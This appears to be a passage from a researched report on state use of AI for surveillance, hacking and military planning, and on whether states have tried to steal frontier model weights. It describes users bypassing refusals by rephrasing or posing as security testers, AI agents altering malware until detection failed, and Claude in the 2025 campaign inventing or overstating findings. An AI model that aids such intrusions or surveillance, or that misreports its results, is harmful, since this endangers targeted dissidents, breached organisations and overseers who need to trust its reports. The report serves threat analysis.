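Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Claude turned sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong followers and leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. Under the template, each dossier was to include anything that could serve as leverage over the person.

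A model can also do the work of a linguist. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters in the country's new army. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It also sorted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be open to pressure, for example because they had money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang. Claude refused several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for fake personas in bulk. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

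Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. Lower costs could still lead agencies to monitor more people, because an agency with few analysts has to concentrate on prominent dissidents. A Chinese police academy student, for instance, used Claude to select ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring of a person's movements.

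### What Chinese users asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of users, probably in China, who were promoting a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for it and to debug code that appeared to belong to it. The tool was meant to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other networks and find calls to protest about human rights in China. The users claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this or tell whether anyone had used the code. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025), published in The New York Times, went further and reported evidence that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool.

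The code mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, a free model from Meta, to analyse the posts. That model has 8 billion weights and fits on one good graphics card. The programmers therefore used a model far below the frontier for the surveillance itself, and ChatGPT for related office work.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) covers two more proposed systems. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define.

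Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and the second did not ask it to build anything. OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government body had used either system, and it did not report how much of the Uyghur proposal ChatGPT wrote. Two other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not answer either question.

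OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found a hashtag from the report on several websites, but hardly anyone had viewed the posts.

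The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" to find, pressure and silence critics. According to one, 300 people worked on it in a single province. The reports also mentioned running AI models locally for monitoring, profiling and translation, and experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI matched some of the harassment to public posts but could not confirm the use of these models.

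OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a request to ChatGPT for a system to monitor "key persons" online. The system would automatically collect posts that the users considered harmful, download videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for. The report gives no evidence that anyone built the monitoring tool.

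### Lakana 360 and other systems in use

The clearest example of a working system comes from Mali. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the country's intelligence service. It monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards and match people against the national biometric register.

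An intelligence officer can also enter a phone number and have a language model write a dossier on the person who uses that number. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from this part of the software. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

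Claude helped design and program Lakana 360 but did not analyse the dossiers. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own premises with other models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Anthropic saw the engineering but not the daily operation. It states that the service has deployed the platform, but its account does not show how well the platform works.

Anthropic's other surveillance cases range from a pilot project to established office routines.

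| Users | Work done with Claude | What Claude refused | How far the system had come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian security units | Building tools to identify social media users and a web interface for "Arman", a central surveillance system; choosing 39 opposition accounts from 155,216 tweets | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but not many of the requests for software | Both units filed their results in Arman |
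| Chinese city police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau | Querying a government surveillance database; writing daily reports on dissidents | One "stability maintenance" report, until the user rephrased the request | Daily use, with a manual for colleagues |
| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Scoring 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for political sensitivity | None reported | Automated daily briefings |
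| S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and politics | None reported | Pilot stage |

One of the Iranian organisations claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, or about 18 a day. This case, the others in the table and the one in Mali all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its more capable Fable or Mythos models.

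### Who is missing from the records

A developer can investigate only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that hostile users increasingly combine several models, so each company may see only part of an operation. No developer can see how an open-weight model is used on a police server. The records therefore probably miss most of the use that agencies hide most carefully, and overrepresent people who carelessly paste official reports into a foreign chatbot.

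Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they do not show how common state surveillance with Claude is. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its cases looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. Anthropic's later cases look much more institutional, with templates, manuals and daily schedules. This may reflect a change over those months, but the two companies also have different users and different ways of detecting misuse.

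The selection also affects which countries appear. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that look for people who break their rules. Both bar users in China, so a Chinese official breaks a rule by logging in. OpenAI also presents its reports as part of a contest between "democratic AI" and authoritarian governments. A government that uses a model for surveillance under a contract that allows it would not appear in such a report. The absence of American agencies from the surveillance cases is therefore not evidence that they do not use AI this way.

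### State hackers and Gemini

Google can observe state hackers through their use of its Gemini models and through the break-ins that Mandiant investigates. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were experimenting with Gemini to fix code, research software flaws and develop tools. They mostly failed to get past Gemini's safeguards or to gain new offensive abilities.

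By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported malware, already in active use, that relied on AI to change its behaviour as it ran. The May 2026 edition described "industrial-scale application" of AI models by hackers. But many recorded uses were ordinary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* lists coding, gathering information about targets and looking up publicly known flaws.

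Other companies have reported similar findings to Google's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence needs and who used ChatGPT for help with deceptive emails and short programs. At least one had registered with an address that had reportedly also sent deceptive emails, an unusually direct link between an AI account and a hacking campaign. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) found that Russian and North Korean groups also used commercial AI.

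The most developed Russian case comes from Anthropic, which links a group it calls GTG-20006 to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When a security product recognised the group's malicious software, AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) altered the software until the product no longer recognised it. This automation takes away much of the time defenders used to gain by exposing a tool.

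### The Claude campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

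The hackers picked the targets, and several instances of Claude worked on them in parallel. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The hackers decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The hackers got this help by pretending to be security professionals testing a client's defences.

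Claude was also unreliable, often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it claimed to have obtained, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers complained that the report gave them little to check. It does not name the victims, set out the evidence for blaming the Chinese state, or list technical traces, such as the addresses of attack servers, that would let another company look for the same intruders. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define a unit of work. If each request counts equally, a thousand automated scans count for more than the decision about whom to attack.

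Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious research to frighten people into regulating open models, such as those Meta published. Anthropic has an interest in showing that AI is powerful and needs careful developers. But it admitted in the report that its product helped spies break into government agencies and that its safeguards did not prevent this. A year later, other companies found hackers dividing work between people and models in a similar way, which makes Anthropic's account easier to believe.

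### ARTEX and VAPOR PANDA

The later intrusions used ARTEX, a free program that connects a user-supplied language model to hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. The developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies and a commercial edition remained in circulation.

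On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described the use of ARTEX by a China-linked espionage group that the company has tracked since 2021. In the 11 days from 17 October, one ARTEX installation attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

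CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, confirmed in its report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. But the company told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140. The larger number is an estimate that includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hackers got in.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that a person can type at most about 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He told Korean reporters that the danger lay in the speed and scale of familiar attacks rather than in a new kind of attack (Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*). A human operator was still giving instructions in Chinese. The model sped up an intrusion at a Greek government body, but the intrusion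 relied on keys that the operator supplied from leaked data exported in 2022 and that nobody had changed since (Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026).

VAPOR PANDA ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. One Huawei chip could read that much in about 15 hours at the speed DeepSeek reports for its V4.1 Flash model. Even a modest state hacking team could afford this, and it would not need an American company's servers.

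The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the alert as saying that attackers most often chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. The bureau attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and "lack of observable guardrails" when a user presents the work as a security test. Some intruders gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting a victim. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed online. Amazon's security staff separately found hackers stealing access keys to AI models and using the models to look for more keys.

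Since anyone can download ARTEX, it does not identify an attacker, and the known cases have different suspects:

| Case | Reported result | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Access to more than 2,250 customers' systems | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, according to Microsoft |
| South Korean financial institutions | Personal data on about 67,000 people | Probably a person in China with no confirmed state link, according to CrowdStrike |
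| Theft of AI access keys | Stolen keys that paid for further thefts | Various China-linked groups, according to Amazon, with moderate confidence |
| Extortion cases since late August | Not specified | Criminals seeking money, according to Google |

### The breaches at American agencies

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against American government systems. The reported breaches involved an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Department of Agriculture. Police forces use the FBI database to share arrest warrants and run background checks. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach exposed no classified information and that the agency had resolved it.

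The suspicion of China comes from unnamed officials. No American agency has publicly confirmed it, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Bloomberg. Gulf News notes that the FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX to these breaches, and that Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not show that the same group was responsible. China has denied the accusations. Investigators had not established whether the intruders took anything especially sensitive.

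If the officials are right, state hackers can get into sensitive government networks with a public tool and widely available models. If a criminal or a lone hacker was responsible, such access no longer requires a state's resources. Either way, a frontier model would seem less necessary for intrusions of this kind.

### Where public models fall short

State-linked users wanted help from AI enough that they used VPNs to reach American models that were closed to them, reworded requests after refusals and wrote manuals for their colleagues. A government that values this help so highly might also want a better model under its own control.

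The same records show how much such users can already do without Claude or ChatGPT. Klein told Axios that some switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too troublesome. Mali's platform runs without Claude, the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and VAPOR PANDA used DeepSeek for most of its work.

Hacking gives states a stronger reason than surveillance does to want more capable models. According to Republic World, ARTEX attacks rely on known flaws that the victims have not yet repaired. A model that could find unknown flaws would also work against organisations that repair known ones promptly, and the best closed models are well ahead of open ones at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic found no hacking or surveillance with Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. Its safeguards may have kept state users out,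 or some of those users may have escaped notice. If the safeguards worked, stealing the weights would be one of the few ways for a state to use those models' full hacking ability.

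## Tenders, contracts and military papers: what armed forces want from these models

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases online, and its researchers publish papers and patents on language models. American forces buy similar technology under contracts that the suppliers often announce. These records are more specific than speeches about military AI, but they mostly leave out secret programmes.

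### ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Llama

In a paper from June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) traced some of the six to two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. It quotes Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, as calling this the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models.

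ChatBIT was small even for its time. It was built on a Llama model with 13 billion weights, which fill about 26 gigabytes and fit on one data-centre graphics card. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model of July 2026, has about 215 times as many weights. Accounts conflict on which version of Llama ChatBIT used. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but give the release date of the original Llama, February 2023.

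The researchers trained the model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama had already learned language from its original training. The added records can teach it military vocabulary and the expected form of an answer, but they probably don't improve its reasoning much.

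The researchers tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on a Llama model of the same size. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These measures favour a chatbot trained on similar texts, whether or not it understands them better. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna did not.

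Press reports also said that ChatBIT had beaten models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The 90% figure came from Vicuna's developers, who had tested general conversation rather than military questions. They had compared Vicuna with the weaker ChatGPT of the time and used GPT-4 only to judge the answers.

The researchers intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and hoped to explore its use in strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions later. Reuters could not confirm what it could do, and Fortune (2024) noted that nobody knew whether the PLA was using it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce the ban once anyone could download the files. Meta also called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant" because Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own. On 4 November 2024, three days after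 the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors.

Other Chinese defence researchers tried Llama 2 in simulations. A team at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a separate program adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. The combination raised the score in a simulated air battle by 25 to 31%, according to Cheung. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco studied how Llama 2 could control simulated troops in training exercises.

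### Thousands of tenders

The largest study of PLA requests is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers picked these out of a larger collection using keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

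The "AI-related" category includes driverless vehicles, data storage and specialised chips, so far fewer than 9,000 requests were for language models. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by use, because many were vague or combined several uses. They also did not cite individual documents, which are no longer online, so readers cannot check the quotations.

A contract is better evidence than a request because it shows that a supplier agreed to deliver something. CSET's earlier study of contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), drew on 2,857 award notices from the same two years, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 won more than once, so the PLA was evidently trying out many suppliers.

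PLA units began asking for DeepSeek by name in early 2025. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records and reported in October 2025 that a dozen tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, while one mentioned Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of purchasing documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build the requested tools. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that appear on the PLA's purchasing platform every day.

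### Intelligence analysis

PLA units asked for software that would translate Ukrainian documents, recognise the voices of foreign leaders in recordings, and write weekly and monthly reports. In such a system, one program turns speech into text, and a language model translates the text, extracts names, places and dates, and drafts a summary for an analyst. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, quotes a request from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would do most of this and also analyse flight paths and compare images.

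Open models can already handle this work, and a mistake on one article matters little when analysts compare many. A frontier model would probably be better with slang, deliberate ambiguity and conflicting reports. Some units also wanted forecasts of unrest and political tension based on news, social media and business data. A better model would help less with forecasting, because much of what decides such events never appears in the data.

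### Planning and decision support

A decision support system gathers reports on the position and condition of forces, suggests actions and estimates their results, and the commander then chooses what to do. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote in 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the calculation, and the language model may have set up the scenarios or explained the results.

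Frontier models are most likely to outperform open ones in military planning, because a plan has many interdependent steps and one overlooked constraint can ruin it. But an army would struggle to prove that the stronger model was better, because it cannot run a war plan in advance to see whether it works, as a programmer can with code.

PLA experts have had trouble with the open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They described DeepSeek's V3 as more compact and better suited to these vehicles, although DeepSeek published both models with 671 billion weights. They also found that V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other military researchers admitted they had tested on small samples. A better model might make fewer dangerous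 suggestions, but these reports are too weak to show how much better it would need to be.

### Drones and targeting

Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Probasco and colleagues describe a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another unit asked for DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles.

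A drone needs software small enough to run on board, because an enemy can jam its radio link. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes and would not fit. In a control centre, a large model could turn a commander's instruction into a task for each drone, but an open model can probably do that well enough, and slow answers would be a bigger problem than slightly worse ones. A frontier model might be more useful to engineers for writing and testing the drones' software.

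Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. Many involved recognising ships in satellite pictures or submarines by their sound, two areas in which the PLA wants to reduce American advantages at sea. Specialised programs trained on labelled images or recordings do this, so a military with few recordings of American submarines cannot make up for the shortage with a better language model.

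The PLA's other requests were very varied:

| Use | Example from the documents | What a frontier model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber training | A practice network linked to DeepSeek with "intelligent attack" functions (Anhui province, March 2025) | Much, since closed models lead in hacking |
| Psychological operations | A library of fake video, sound and text in at least ten languages | Little, since open models write convincing text and specialised programs alter faces |
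| Base security | More than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses | Almost nothing |
| Weapons research | Models of how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek and Qwen | Perhaps much, in writing code and proposing experiments |
| Testing encryption | AI to measure the strength of several ciphers | Potentially a great deal |

The request about encryption best supports the case for stealing a frontier model, because unreleased American models have found weaknesses in cryptography. One of the ciphers was probably MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect the PLA wanted to decrypt old recorded messages as well as current ones. But the unit may only have wanted to choose safer ciphers for itself.

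The models that armed forces want can be modest. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips to run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with 70 billion and 32 billion weights for radar and infrared research. The 70-billion version was probably one DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, so PLA researchers may still have been using Meta's work indirectly.

### Why DeepSeek was popular

PLA units can download DeepSeek's models for free, run them on their own computers and adapt them to Chinese chips. Reuters also links the models' popularity to what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. Washington has the same concern. A US government order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian agencies' systems, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican committee chairmen want to bar all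 Chinese models from federal systems. A military that distrusts foreign software would also have reason to distrust a stolen model.

Some Chinese military researchers nevertheless wanted the abilities of American closed models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a review of more than 80 papers and patents, which showed researchers training Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is stronger evidence of demand for frontier models than any of the DeepSeek tenders, though the researchers got what they needed without the models' weights.

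### American contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

The American armed forces can buy frontier models directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks through the software company Palantir.

American plans resemble the Chinese ones. Probasco and colleagues compare the PLA's decision support requests with the US Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and marks possible targets for people to review. Reuters notes that the US military aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Chinese defence leaders have also promised to keep weapons under human control, but neither commitment specifies exactly how much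 a person must decide.

Anthropic wanted firmer limits in its contract, including assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for how easily AI could assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life.

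The Pentagon refused any restrictions. It wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose, and held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. A spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the uses that worried Anthropic, so its refusal does not prove that it planned them, though it did want to make that decision itself.

In early 2026 the talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a company's products from military contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability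 to influence its models was a security risk. The rulings concern separate designations, so the second did not simply overturn the first.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

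The case shows that a government can have lawful access to a frontier model and still object to the developer's control over it. Stealing the weights would remove much of that control, but the Pentagon could more easily buy from Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified networks around the time the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed.

In a similar dispute in September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud storage and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

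### From request to working system

The purchasing records are weak evidence of what the PLA can do. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the requests led to working products. Most requests had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months, which suggests they were for trials and prototypes. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system. Patents are no better as evidence, because an inventor can patent a design without building it.

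A few products exist. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can perform support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour and that Reuters describes as powered by DeepSeek. Driving at that speed requires software that reacts to camera images in a fraction of a second, so the language model more likely interprets orders or plans routes. The Decoder notes that China displayed driverless ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at its parade in September 2025, though the parade did not show how well their software works.

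These documents also leave out the PLA's most secret projects, because the PLA advertises openly partly to reach companies that have not worked for it before. It would not ask for a stolen American model on a public website, so the absence of such a request proves nothing. The many requests for DeepSeek do show that ordinary units expected lawfully available models to be useful. Most of the published examples also predate the strongest models of 2026.

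The American researchers McFaul and Bresnick used their findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, shortly before a congressional committee discussed them. They acknowledge that public documents cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI, and many of the documents they read required Chinese technology.

China's military newspaper often insists that AI cannot replace a commander. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Lim (2026) counted 45 articles in 2018, and 153 in 2025, that affirmed the commander's right to make the final decision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim contrasts this message with the removal of many senior officers. By one estimate, only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts now have a permanent holder. Probasco and colleagues think distrust of its officers is one reason the PLA wants decision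 support.

Lim doubts that AI can solve this problem. Officers who fear punishment may exaggerate how ready their units are, and a planning system would then use false figures. A more capable model might detect some contradictions, but it could not determine how many missiles were in a depot if everyone responsible for counting them had lied.

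## Incident reports: has a state tried to steal a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This was still true a year later. The newspaper report of 4 December 2026 on security at OpenAI and Anthropic, summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), concerns what state hackers could do to the two companies rather than anything they had done.

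The public record includes cases of leaked weights, break-ins at AI companies and employees accused of taking secrets. Most have no known link to a state. Where investigators have found or suspect one, there is no sign that anyone took weights.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced its first four Llama models, the largest with 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone, including a state, could download them. Meta had already given copies to many outsiders, so the leaker did not need to hack anything. The leaker's name never became public, and nothing points to a government.

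The French company Mistral lost a model in a similar way. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company then offered only as an online service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Again, no state is known to have been involved.

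### Outsiders who got part of the way

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company's technology worked. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI, according to SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns* (2024). With no police investigation, the view that no state was involved rests on OpenAI's own judgement.

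Three years later, members of a private Discord channel, who collected information about unreleased AI models, got access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was running from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup (Fortune, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

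The group used the model regularly and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration, though it did not use the model for hacking (Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). It still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April 2026. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond one supplier's systems, according to The Next Web.

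The group could send questions to Mythos, but it did not get the model's weights, and Anthropic could shut off its access. The group has no known connection to any state. Still, the case shows that some routes into an AI company take little effort. An intelligence service with a source at the same contractor could have used the model just as easily, and it would have kept its access secret, whereas the group showed the model to a journalist.

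Criminals have also attacked software used with AI models. In March 2026 a gang called TeamPCP claimed to have tampered with several widely used programs, including LiteLLM, which connects a company's software to models from different providers. The altered code stole cloud passwords and access keys, and the gang made money from these by working with extortion groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that intruders with this kind of access could use a company's own AI systems to find and take sensitive data. It reported no theft of model weights.

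### State hackers in Microsoft's email

In two incidents, state hackers broke into Microsoft, whose cloud ran OpenAI's models. In the first, a Chinese group began reading American officials' email in May 2023. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that let them forge proof that they had logged in. Staff at the US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In 2024, a US government review board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The key was far smaller than a model's weights, but Microsoft would have guarded it closely.

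The second intrusion began in late November 2023. Midnight Blizzard, which the United States attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no multi-factor authentication. The hackers used that account to reach the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. They first looked for what the company knew about Midnight Blizzard.

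Microsoft detected the hackers on 12 January 2024. A week later it said it had no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems. In March it reported that they had used secrets found in the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft has never reported that they reached an AI model. But it revised its first statement about source code in less than two months, which is a reason to treat any early assurance from a hacked company as provisional.

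### Linwei Ding and the missing link to Beijing

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which made the copying harder to detect. Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first.

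Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). These plans for the hardware and software used to train models could help a company build a data centre, but they would not give it a working model.

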